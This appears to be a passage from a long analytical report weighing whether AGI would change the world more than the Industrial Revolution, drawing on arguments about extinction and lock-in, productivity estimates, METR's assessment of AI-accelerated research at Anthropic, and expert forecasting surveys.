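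The sceptic can also question the duration. Extinction is permanent, but humanity might not have lasted a billion years anyway. If other dangers had a 1% chance of ending it each century, it would survive on average only about another hundred centuries. The total in the last row would then fall from ten million to about 100, and a one in ten chance of extinction would add only 10 to AGI's expected effect. So the huge figure in the table depends on people eventually making the world very safe from everything else. For lock-in, the sceptic can argue that no regime would last a million years.

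Another response is to give distant effects little or no weight. If each year counts for 1% less than the year before, the whole future counts for about as much as the next hundred years would at full weight. A regime that lasted a million years would then matter barely more than one that lasted five centuries. Discounting is an effective reply to concerns about lock-in, but a weaker one to concerns about extinction, which would kill everyone alive at the time. Most people would probably also give extinction a size well above 1 per century, since it would destroy far more than industrialisation added.

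A sceptic could also refuse to multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. MacAskill admits that philosophers have no good theory of how to do this. But a one in ten risk is not tiny, so this objection helps only a sceptic who has already argued that the risk is extremely small.

### What history suggests about permanence

Few human choices have had effects that lasted for thousands of years, as Garfinkel said in a 2018 talk, and he named the major religions as the clearest exceptions. In a 2020 interview, he said that states seem to have something like a half-life (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*). Ancient Egypt was a great power for thousands of years, yet its culture has little influence today. If a state's influence halved every 500 years, about a thousandth of it would remain after 5,000 years and about a millionth after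 10,000.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that the usual causes of a regime's collapse might disappear. Foreign enemies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years, but a world government would have none. Human leaders die and their successors change course, but AI systems need not age. New technology has also changed people's values, as when the printing press helped Protestantism spread, but this would stop if there were nothing important left to invent. Officials running as software would have no reason to join a revolt if their goals matched the regime's.

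The evidence about ageing is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that changes of leader were by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so a regime would have to remove several causes of collapse at once to last.

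History is therefore good evidence that institutions run by people do not last, but weaker evidence about whether institutions run by AI would. Garfinkel acknowledged that values written into software might be harder to change than traditional institutions. He was less sure that anything people do now would still matter by the time software held such values, especially if that took a long time.

The historical record is also weak evidence that human extinction is unlikely, because nobody could have observed an earlier one. The rarity of lasting institutions does not show that technologies have only temporary effects. Nearly everyone still eats farmed food, even though the earliest farming societies have vanished.

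### Whether good and bad effects cancel

AGI could have a smaller expected effect if people subtract its harms from its benefits. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance of doing five times as much good as the Industrial Revolution, a 20% chance of doing five times as much harm, and a 50% chance of doing half as much good. With signs, the average is

0.3 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

This person expects AGI to bring less net benefit than the Industrial Revolution did. But if only the size of the change counts, the negative value becomes positive and the average rises to 2.75. In half of all cases, AGI would also change the world five times as much as the Industrial Revolution did, for better or worse.

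The signed average is the right measure for deciding whether to speed up AGI development, but how much AGI would change the world depends only on the size of the change. A signed average near zero may mean that little will happen, or that wonderful and terrible outcomes are about equally likely.

Past transitions also had both good and bad effects. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that he would probably call the Industrial Revolution positive, since living standards and democracy rose with it. Farming seems to have brought worse health, more slavery and more autocratic rule. People who think farming's effects were mixed do not usually conclude that it changed the world only a little.

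### Counting AGI among the effects of the Industrial Revolution

Another argument for a smaller effect is that AGI depends on the Industrial Revolution, because AGI requires computers and computers could not have been built without industry. One could therefore count everything AGI does as a further consequence of the Industrial Revolution. AGI's effect could then never be the larger of the two, because the Industrial Revolution's effect would include it.

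Let *D* be everything the Industrial Revolution changed apart from AGI, and *A* everything AGI changes. If AGI's effects also count as effects of the Industrial Revolution, the Industrial Revolution's total effect is *D* + *A*, which is larger than *A* whenever both are positive. This is true however large *A* is, so we can't learn from the argument what AGI would do. Someone could accept it and still expect AGI to transform the galaxy. The same reasoning always ranks an earlier cause above a later one it led to, so it makes farming more important than the Industrial Revolution and the first use of fire more important than farming.

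Even if the Industrial Revolution's total effect includes AGI's, it can be smaller in size than AGI's if industrialisation's other effects were good and AGI's were harmful. For example, if industrialisation otherwise did 1 unit of good and AGI did 10 units of harm, the Industrial Revolution's total would be −9, compared with −10 for AGI.

The causal count also assumes that AGI would never have existed if Britain had not industrialised. If another country would have industrialised 300 years later, the Industrial Revolution only brought AGI forward by 300 years, which is 0.00003% of a billion years. The delay might still have mattered, because a different society would have built AGI and might have given it different values. But a fair comparison has to treat both events alike, so it can't compare the Industrial Revolution with a world that never industrialised while comparing AGI with a world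 that got it later.

It is more useful to compare what each event added to the world as it stood. The Industrial Revolution's effect is then the difference between the industrial world before AGI and a continued farming economy, while AGI's effect is the difference between the future with AGI and an industrial world that never built it. AGI's effect could be the larger or the smaller of the two, and the causal link between the events does not settle which. Someone who believes the original claim only because the Industrial Revolution gets credit for AGI's effects is not making a different prediction about the future from anyone else.

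### A large effect that nobody can steer

Many people became interested in AI because they hoped to improve the long-run future. In his 2018 talk, Garfinkel set out their reasoning as three premises: the future matters most, technology will make it very different, and AI is likely to cause especially large changes. He largely accepted all three, but objected that they do not show that working on AI is a good way to influence the future. To do that, a person needs to find something whose outcome is still undecided and would last once decided.

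Garfinkel's example of an Englishman in 1780 who foresaw industrialisation was about this kind of leverage. In the 2020 interview he moved the date to 1750 and considered how such a person might have tried to help a particular country take the lead, or to spread new inventions faster. But Britain's dominance had faded two centuries later, and he doubted that any one person, or even a large organisation, could have changed much. Foreseeing farming in 10,000 BC would have been even less useful.

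These doubts concern influence, not size. Garfinkel did not conclude from them that people should ignore AI. He thought there were at least plausible ways to help, and fewer than a hundred people were then working on them with the very long run in mind.

In a 2020 paper also about influence, MacAskill calls a time influential if a given amount of resources, spent directly on doing good rather than invested for later, could do a great deal of expected good. He argues that people alive today are very unlikely to be among the most influential ever. If humanity spreads to other stars, there may be a trillion trillion people still to come, and one picked at random would have a one in a million trillion chance of being among the million most influential. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance would be one in a hundred million.

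Raising that probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten would take evidence that multiplies the odds by about ten million, whereas a good randomised trial with a barely statistically significant result multiplies them by about three. MacAskill thinks people who believe they live at the decisive moment are more likely to be mistaken than right. The Chinese statesman Li Si held such a belief more than two thousand years ago, when he urged his ruler to unify China because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages".

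MacAskill also argues from past experience that if knowledge keeps growing, people in future centuries should have more influence than people today. Later generations have known more than earlier ones and so have been better able to do good. An educated European in 1600, for example, believed that witches could summon storms and had no idea how long humanity's future might be.

In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that the tiny starting probability comes from assuming that humanity survives. People who think the present is decisive usually think so because humanity might soon die out. If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people now alive are the last, there is a 10% chance that one in 7,700 of them is among the million most influential people living now or in the future. That alone gives a starting probability of about one in 77,000, more than ten trillion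 times MacAskill's lowest figure. Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence should grow over time, since earlier people can affect later ones but not the other way round.

MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Growth of 2% a year cannot continue for 10,000 years, because each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^19 times today's entire economy. If the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth, it probably falls within the next few thousand years, but that does not single out the present century. Ord had questioned MacAskill's comparison by proposing a starting probability that favours earlier people. Another critic, Greg Lewis, had pointed out that donors need only compare the present with times to which they could pass on their money.

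MacAskill has since changed his mind about much of this. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the next five to ten years look special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He also thought that people who reasoned from the details of AI had predicted its progress better than people who expected old trends to continue.

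Even his original argument allows for AGI having a very large effect. In his 2019 forum post *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which preceded the paper, he separated how pivotal a moment is from how much anyone can do about it. A pivotal moment could have little influence in his sense if nobody understood it well enough to act. The argument does count against the view that AGI will soon determine the whole future in a way that people today can control. But AGI could have the same effect if it arrived 500 years from now, when other people would be alive to influence it. AGI could also change the future more than the Industrial Revolution did without being the most important event of all time.

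## What AI in use has done so far

The arguments so far concern AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. Economists can only measure the AI that people already use, which does a small part of that work. Their measurements are weak evidence about how much AGI would eventually change the world, but they test some of the forecasts' assumptions, such as how much AI saves on a task and how quickly firms adopt it.

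### Adding up savings task by task

Many economists estimate AI's effect on productivity by identifying the tasks it can help with, estimating the savings on each, and adding them up. They rely on Hulten's theorem (1978), which holds that a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity in proportion to that activity's share of the economy. If AI cut the cost of 5% of all work by 10%, productivity would rise by 0.5%.

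The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a 2024 working paper published in a journal the following year. He started from an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI would cut the labour cost of these tasks by about 27%, and labour made up a little over half of their total cost. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in total factor productivity of at most 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn, while many others depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success.

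The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the 27% came from people using early chatbots for jobs such as writing and customer support. The assumption that savings would stay near that level is out of date now that coding agents can plan, write and test whole programs. In the second quarter of 2026, staff at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, warns that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Acemoglu's point about tasks with no objective measure of success has held up better, since most of the evidence for rapid progress still comes from tasks with clear answers. It is still unclear whether his assumption about profitability, which concerns costs more than AI's ability, is correct.

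*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reran Acemoglu's formula using experiments with newer models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and extrapolated the trend. It replaced the 27% saving with a productivity gain of 175% and estimated a total gain of about 20% over ten years, thirty times Acemoglu's figure.

Only part of that difference comes from better AI. The calculation also leaves out Acemoglu's assumption that firms would find AI profitable for only 23% of the tasks it could affect. It also treats a 175% increase in output per hour as a 175% saving in labour cost. The saving is 64%, because each task takes 64% less time. With that correction, the formula gives roughly 7%. Restoring the 23% assumption lowers the result to about 1.7%.

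Anthropic's economists had also produced a high estimate. TIME reported their finding that the AI models of the time could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth, and 1.1 points to total factor productivity growth, if use of the models spread fully within a decade. Total factor productivity would then be nearly 12% higher after ten years. The economists based the estimate on people's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from which they inferred that AI made people about five times as productive on the tasks they brought to it. Anthropic's more recent work assumes a much smaller productivity gain on such tasks, between 35% and 57% for 2026, because trials in real workplaces have found smaller gains.

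### Anthropic's three scenarios

That more recent work, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), describes three paths for the American economy up to 2030. It was written for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. Charles Jones's work on bottlenecks supports much of the case for a moderate effect, and Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI. Anthropic sells AI and benefits if investors expect it to have large effects, but in one of the three scenarios AI changes very little.

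Each scenario combines assumptions about what AI will be able to do with assumptions about how people will use it.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker's labour | 50% | 75% | 90% |
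| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth of output in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The core of the calculation is a multiplication like Acemoglu's. In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 30% of work and become 2.2 times as productive at that work. The model measures gains in natural logarithms, so a factor of 2.2 counts as 0.8. Labour receives 60% of income, and 0.30 × 0.8 × 0.6 is about 14%, close to the full model's 13.4% rise in total factor productivity. Output rises by more because AI raises the return on capital, so investors add more of it. In the modest scenario, the same multiplication gives a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity by 2030, about the most that Acemoglu expected over a full ten years.

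The growth rates therefore follow almost directly from the assumptions about ability and use. Korinek and colleagues do not call any scenario a prediction or assign probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios also provide little evidence about whether automated research would make growth explode. Even in the extreme scenario, faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030, partly because better research does not lead to more tasks being automated in the model. Korinek and colleagues say this estimate is probably a lower bound.

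By 2030, none of the scenarios comes close to the Industrial Revolution's 6.6-fold effect on British incomes. If growth then continued at its 2030 rate, the extreme scenario would reach that multiple in about 12 more years, the substantial one in about 53, and the modest one in more than 450. The higher rates would probably not last without robots. The model confines AI almost entirely to cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, so growth would slow as AI ran out of new tasks to take over.

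### Use, productivity and jobs

In late 2025, 18% of American firms used AI, according to Census Bureau data that Korinek and colleagues cite. Larger firms were more likely to use it, so the figure was 32% when weighted by employment. Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) that the Census Bureau's figure had risen to a quarter of firms.

These figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user even if only a few employees use AI for a few tasks. For mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects 14% of tasks and that people use it in a tenth of the cases where they could, which would mean AI was involved in about 1.4% of all work. If it raised productivity on that work by 35–57%, it had raised total factor productivity by only 0.25–0.4% in total. Productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, so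 official statistics could hardly show an effect yet.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, takes the weak statistics more seriously. American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 1.8% in the last quarter of 2025. But a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, grew by only 0.2% over the year. During the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, output per hour grew by about 3% a year, and then the boom faded. Frey thinks we would be lucky if AI matched even that boom.

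His reason is what he calls a "verification tax". A spreadsheet does arithmetic correctly and a search engine finds documents that exist, so people could use the results without redoing the work. AI can write a legal brief that looks right but cites cases that don't exist. In 2026, opposing lawyers found such errors in a court filing by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Someone with the relevant expertise therefore still has to check what AI produces. If a report takes an hour to write and AI drafts it in five minutes, the writer saves 35 minutes when checking the draft takes 20, but loses five when checking takes an hour.

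Frey supports this with two studies. In customer support, where the work is standardised and errors are easy to spot, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with the largest gains among new workers. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced programmers working on software they already knew took about 19% longer when they could use AI.

The second result is out of date, and no reliable newer result has replaced it. METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more programmers and newer tools, but concluded that the new data were unreliable. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, as METR (2026) reported in February. Those who benefited most from AI were probably the least willing to work without it, so the study would underestimate how useful AI was. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took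 part.

Checking also matters less as AI becomes more reliable. Law firms review what junior lawyers write and still find them worth employing, and AGI that made no more mistakes than a good lawyer should need no more checking than one. Where the law makes a particular person responsible, that person would still have to review the work. Frey's argument therefore explains well why current AI disappoints in some jobs, but it gives much weaker support to the view that AGI would. His argument about training could remain relevant for longer. If firms stop hiring junior lawyers and analysts because AI writes the first drafts, they may later have too few experts to find its mistakes.

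The effect on jobs also looks small so far. The literature review in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish administrative records that show little change in earnings or hours after workers adopted chatbots. It also describes research in which firms that invested in AI grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Acemoglu's method would leave out much of that benefit because it counts only savings on work that people already do. In American data, Korinek and colleagues find relatively muted effects on the labour market, even as AI use has grown quickly. The evidence on starting wages in the occupations most exposed to AI is mixed.

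### Telling a delay from a small effect

Weak productivity figures are common in the early years of a general-purpose technology, meaning one that many industries can use in many ways. The first American power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power in the country's factories. They supplied about half by 1920, and manufacturing productivity rose rapidly in the 1920s.

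Factory owners had good reasons to delay switching from steam to electricity. A steam engine drove every machine in a building through long shafts and belts, so owners built several storeys around the shafts and placed machines according to how much power they needed. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel and changed little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them use single-storey buildings and arrange machines in the order the work was done. To do this, owners had to abandon factories that still worked, and engineers and managers had to learn how to design the new ones.

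Computers followed a similar course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The boom that Frey describes began several years later. Firms had to redesign their supply chains, records and jobs before computers could save much.

Reorganisation can make productivity look worse at first. Suppose a firm with 100 workers moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning how the firm works. Its output falls by about 10% that year. The redesign may be worth more than the lost output, but statisticians do not usually count it as an investment, although they would count a new building. When the new system starts working, output rises with no recorded investment to explain the increase. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve.

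People can blame disappointing figures on a delay indefinitely, so anyone who does needs to say what would prove them wrong. Total output is a poor test for now, because the three scenarios in Anthropic's model differ by only a few tenths of a per cent of GDP before mid-2026, and nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027. Korinek and colleagues accept that muted effects are consistent both with a technology whose impact will stay small and with the early stage of a much larger change. Anthropic's economists told Axios in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two could show which path the economy is on, though other economic shocks could hide the early signs.

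Firms that adopted AI early should provide a better test. If reorganisation holds AI back, their gains should keep growing for years and be largest where managers have redesigned jobs around it. If AI's effect is small, the gains should level off even at firms that use it everywhere. Electric motors were already good at turning machinery in 1900, so the delay came almost entirely from their users. With AI, part of the delay comes from the technology itself, so it would also help to repeat the same workplace trials with each new generation. If savings per task stopped rising as models improved, that would be evidence for a small effect from this kind of AI.

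The share of tasks that people do with AI, multiplied by the saving on each task, is a better guide to AI's economic effect than the share of firms that use it. A quarter of firms might use AI because it is transforming their work, or because a subscription is cheap. Researchers can measure both the share of tasks and the savings years before the result becomes visible in GDP.

### Faster progress in AI research

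The strongest evidence of a large change comes from inside Anthropic, an AI company. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up research there. They examined company data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no money from Anthropic but used its AI for free.

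METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

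Outsiders can check only part of this. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on models the company has kept for internal use.

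Whether AI itself caused the acceleration matters for the feedback loop in which AI does research that improves AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. One of those causes may be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023, and that scores for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as those for other models.

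METR's headline figure implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that progress comes from more training computing as well as better algorithms. If better algorithms alone doubled the overall rate of progress, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing to run experiments. If labour and computing matter equally to improving algorithms, researchers' effective labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, Cotra guesses that the true figure is now around ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve.

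Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would also buy more computing for their experiments. He uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much effective labour if computing for experiments stays at its old level, but only twice as much if that computing also doubles. After allowing for extra computing, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI, which would still make AI a major cause. His correction implies that the feedback loop is more expensive and probably slower, since chips cost money and take time to build.

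Even if Cotra's figures are right, progress may not keep accelerating. If making researchers ten times as productive only doubles the rate of progress, the next doubling will require another very large gain in productivity. Cotra still thinks the process could compound quickly, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over that period, but Anthropic redacted much of the analysis behind this finding as well.

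Under Anthropic's safety policy, the company reaches a threshold for AI-driven research when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the company's July models had already passed its early-warning threshold. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

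### How AI can improve quickly while output grows slowly

METR's findings and Frey's can both be right, because they are about different things. AI research is a very small part of the economy. If the people who do it earned 0.1% of national income and AI made them ten times as productive, the same research would cost 0.09% of national income less, a saving too small to show up in any official statistic. AI research is also unusually well suited to AI. Much of it is programming, computers can test many of the results, and the people doing it have the newest models and strong reasons to use them.

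More capable AI adds little to the economy until people use it. *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (NPR, 2026) quotes Korinek as saying that if AI "can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. In one scenario in his model, AI becomes able to help with all cognitive work tomorrow and more than doubles productivity whenever someone uses it. Total factor productivity would rise by about 3% if people used it in a tenth of the cases where they could, and by about 18% if they used it in 60% of them, with no further improvement in AI. Bottlenecks in physical work and other tasks would then limit further growth.

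Even if progress on benchmarks doubles in speed, AI's economic value may not grow twice as fast. A higher score may come from solving harder mathematics problems, while a hospital or an insurer is waiting for AI that makes fewer mistakes on routine cases. Reducing those mistakes could add little or no economic value for years, until AI becomes reliable enough for many uses at once.

METR's assessment is therefore better evidence about when AGI might arrive than about how much AGI would change the world. Rapid progress could even lengthen the delay before productivity rises. A firm that expects much better AI next year has a reason to postpone redesigning its work around this year's, whereas a factory owner in 1900 could expect an electric motor to remain useful for decades.

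## What experts, bets and market prices say

Statistics on current AI don't show how large AGI's effect would be, so many people look instead at what informed people expect and how investors use their money. Most experts think that by 2040 AI will probably have changed the world less than the Industrial Revolution did. Few surveys have asked about the effect of AGI once it exists, so it is much harder to tell how many experts would expect that to be smaller too.

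### A panel of experts on AI's effect by 2040

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has regularly surveyed experts about AI since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The 339 experts who took part were 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Ten of the computer scientists were among the 200 most cited authors in AI, and 54 of the economists were professors. The institute also surveyed 60 "superforecasters", people with a record of predicting world events unusually accurately, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

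Experts who agree to forecast AI may differ from those who decline. About 28% of the participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI, compared with 14% of the people the institute invited. Employees of leading AI labs made up 8% of participants and 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

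One survey question uses the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society. Respondents estimate the probability that AI's "net impact on human society" will have reached each level by the end of 2040. The percentages below come from the April and May 2026 survey described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

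| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | Credit cards, social media | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity, automobiles | 35% | 34% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10, epoch-defining event | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution or larger by 2040, and a 65% chance of a smaller one. In the 2025 survey, experts put the chance of the larger effect at 32%, and the public put it at 22%.

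The 35% may be a little too high as an estimate of industrial-sized effects. Someone who thought AI would matter about as much as the wheel could choose level 9 and still expect a smaller change than the Industrial Revolution, which was far larger than anything before it on Muehlhauser's measures. The institute's publications give different examples for level 9. The 2025 questionnaire lists the three in the table, Murphy and colleagues' summary mentions the printing press and the Industrial Revolution, and the 2026 report mentions only agriculture. Respondents probably saw the same list both times, because the institute describes the 2026 question as a repeat.

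Between the two surveys, opinion moved towards level 8 more than level 9. Among those who answered both, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%. In 2025 superforecasters had most often chosen level 7. The institute's next survey, in May and June 2026, was about major risks, and its report includes no newer answers on the Richter scale.

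The experts put most of the probability below level 9, but their answers can still imply an expected effect larger than the Industrial Revolution's. The scale is roughly logarithmic, but the questionnaire gives no ratio between levels. If each level is ten times the one below and level 9 is set at 1, level 10 adds 0.11 × 10 = 1.1 to the experts' average, level 9 adds 0.24, and everything else adds about 0.04, for a total of nearly 1.4. If the ratio is only three, the total is about 0.7. The expected effect passes the Industrial Revolution's when the ratio is a little over six.

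Nobody can check these answers against events, because the question has no objective resolution. The institute pays people according to their accuracy on questions that do, but for this one it could only offer prizes for thoughtful explanations. The word "net" is also somewhat ambiguous, since a respondent might subtract AI's harms from its benefits and give a lower level to a future in which both were enormous.

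Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the forecasts of economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy experts, and these were rarely statistically significant. The panel therefore provides little evidence that economists are more sceptical about AI than technologists are. The larger difference is between the panel and the heads of AI companies, who expect human-level or superhuman AI much sooner.

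### Why 2040 is too early to test the claim

The panel's forecasts for 2040 mostly concern a world without AGI. In the 2026 survey, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of skill on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median year of 2047.

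Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. We can infer little from the Richter answers about how likely an effect of level 9 or above would be if AGI arrived by then. If such an effect were certain, futures with AGI would account for 20 of the experts' 35 percentage points, and futures without it for the other 15. If AGI made no difference, the chance would be 35%, the same as the overall chance. The answers are therefore consistent with any figure from 35% to 100%, assuming AGI does not make a large effect less likely. This calculation is rough because it mixes average and median answers, but better data of the same kind would not narrow the range much.

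It does suggest that many panellists think AI could match the Industrial Revolution without meeting the institute's definition of AGI. They also have to count only the effects AI has had by 2040, so someone who expected AGI in 2039 and an enormous transformation by 2060 could reasonably choose level 8.

In another question to the panel, Murphy and colleagues described three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each one in that year. The average expert answered 23% for "rapid" progress, in which AI can surpass the best human minds and robots can fix the plumbing in any home. This figure is better read as a predicted share of votes than as a probability, because someone certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" would also answer 23%. Murphy and colleagues had reported it as the chance of rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research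 Institute revised its report after readers pointed out the problem.

### What people expect if AI becomes very capable

No major survey of economists or machine-learning researchers appears to include a direct question about whether AGI would change the world more or less than the Industrial Revolution did. A few include related questions that assume very capable AI.

The closest evidence on economists' views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study of how AI might affect the United States. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same name, 69 prominent economists, 52 specialists in AI or AI policy, 38 people with strong forecasting records and 401 members of the public responded between October 2025 and February 2026. The median respondent in each group expected annual growth of 2.5%, compared with the 1.7–2% that official and private forecasters usually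 assume.

The experts then considered a future of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks. They expected growth to rise to around 4% a year, and labour force participation to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. If growth reached 4% in 2030 and stayed there, the economy in 2050 would be about one and a half times as large as with 2% growth. At that rate, it would take nearly a century to match the 6.6-fold effect of Britain's acceleration. So even when experts assume extremely capable AI, they typically expect it to raise output by 2050 much less than industrialisation did.

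When everyone in the survey considered the same scenarios, most of the disagreement came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Persuading economists that AGI was coming would therefore not be enough to make them expect explosive growth. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), however, published growth estimates differ so much largely because AI researchers anticipate AGI and most economists do not.

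In 2022, AI Impacts surveyed 738 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences and asked them to assume that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. This assumption is stronger than AGI because it includes all physical work. Technology could also improve ten times as fast without economic growth rising tenfold, if bottlenecks held back its use. AI Impacts did not ask for a comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but most respondents would probably still expect full automation to matter at least as much.

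Other surveys of economists set a deadline and do not assume AGI. *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026) reports that the Financial Times asked 94 economists in October 2026 about the next ten years, and 54% expected many or nearly all of the G20 economies to gain significantly in growth and productivity from AI. The Kent Clark Center, which polls prominent economists, asked whether AI would substantially raise the growth of income per person in the United States and Western Europe within a decade. Acemoglu commented that there was "huge uncertainty" and that the applications needed for substantial growth did not yet exist. An economist could expect the gains described in either survey and still expect far less than an industrial revolution, because half a percentage point of extra growth would be significant by ordinary standards.

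The public's answers depend a lot on how researchers ask. On the Richter scale, the American public expects less of AI than experts do. But when Korinek and colleagues surveyed American adults, the median respondent's answers fit the "substantial" scenario in their model, where growth reaches 5.4% by 2030. That is more than twice what the median economist expected. Few people have a settled opinion on AI and GDP, so neither result is much evidence about what will happen.

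Surveys on growth also leave out most of what might make AGI important for the long-run future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports expert forecasts of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The same experts gave a roughly 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040.

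A catastrophe just above the threshold might not change the world for long, since the Black Death killed a similar share of people and left no lasting mark on Muehlhauser's charts. But if one in a hundred of these catastrophes ended in extinction, the chance of extinction would be 0.1%. That is a hundred times the probability at which AGI would match the Industrial Revolution's expected effect, if humanity could otherwise last a billion years. Someone could accept the experts' forecasts of 4% growth and of catastrophe, and conclude that AGI would have a smaller expected effect than the Industrial Revolution on output but a larger one on the world's trajectory.

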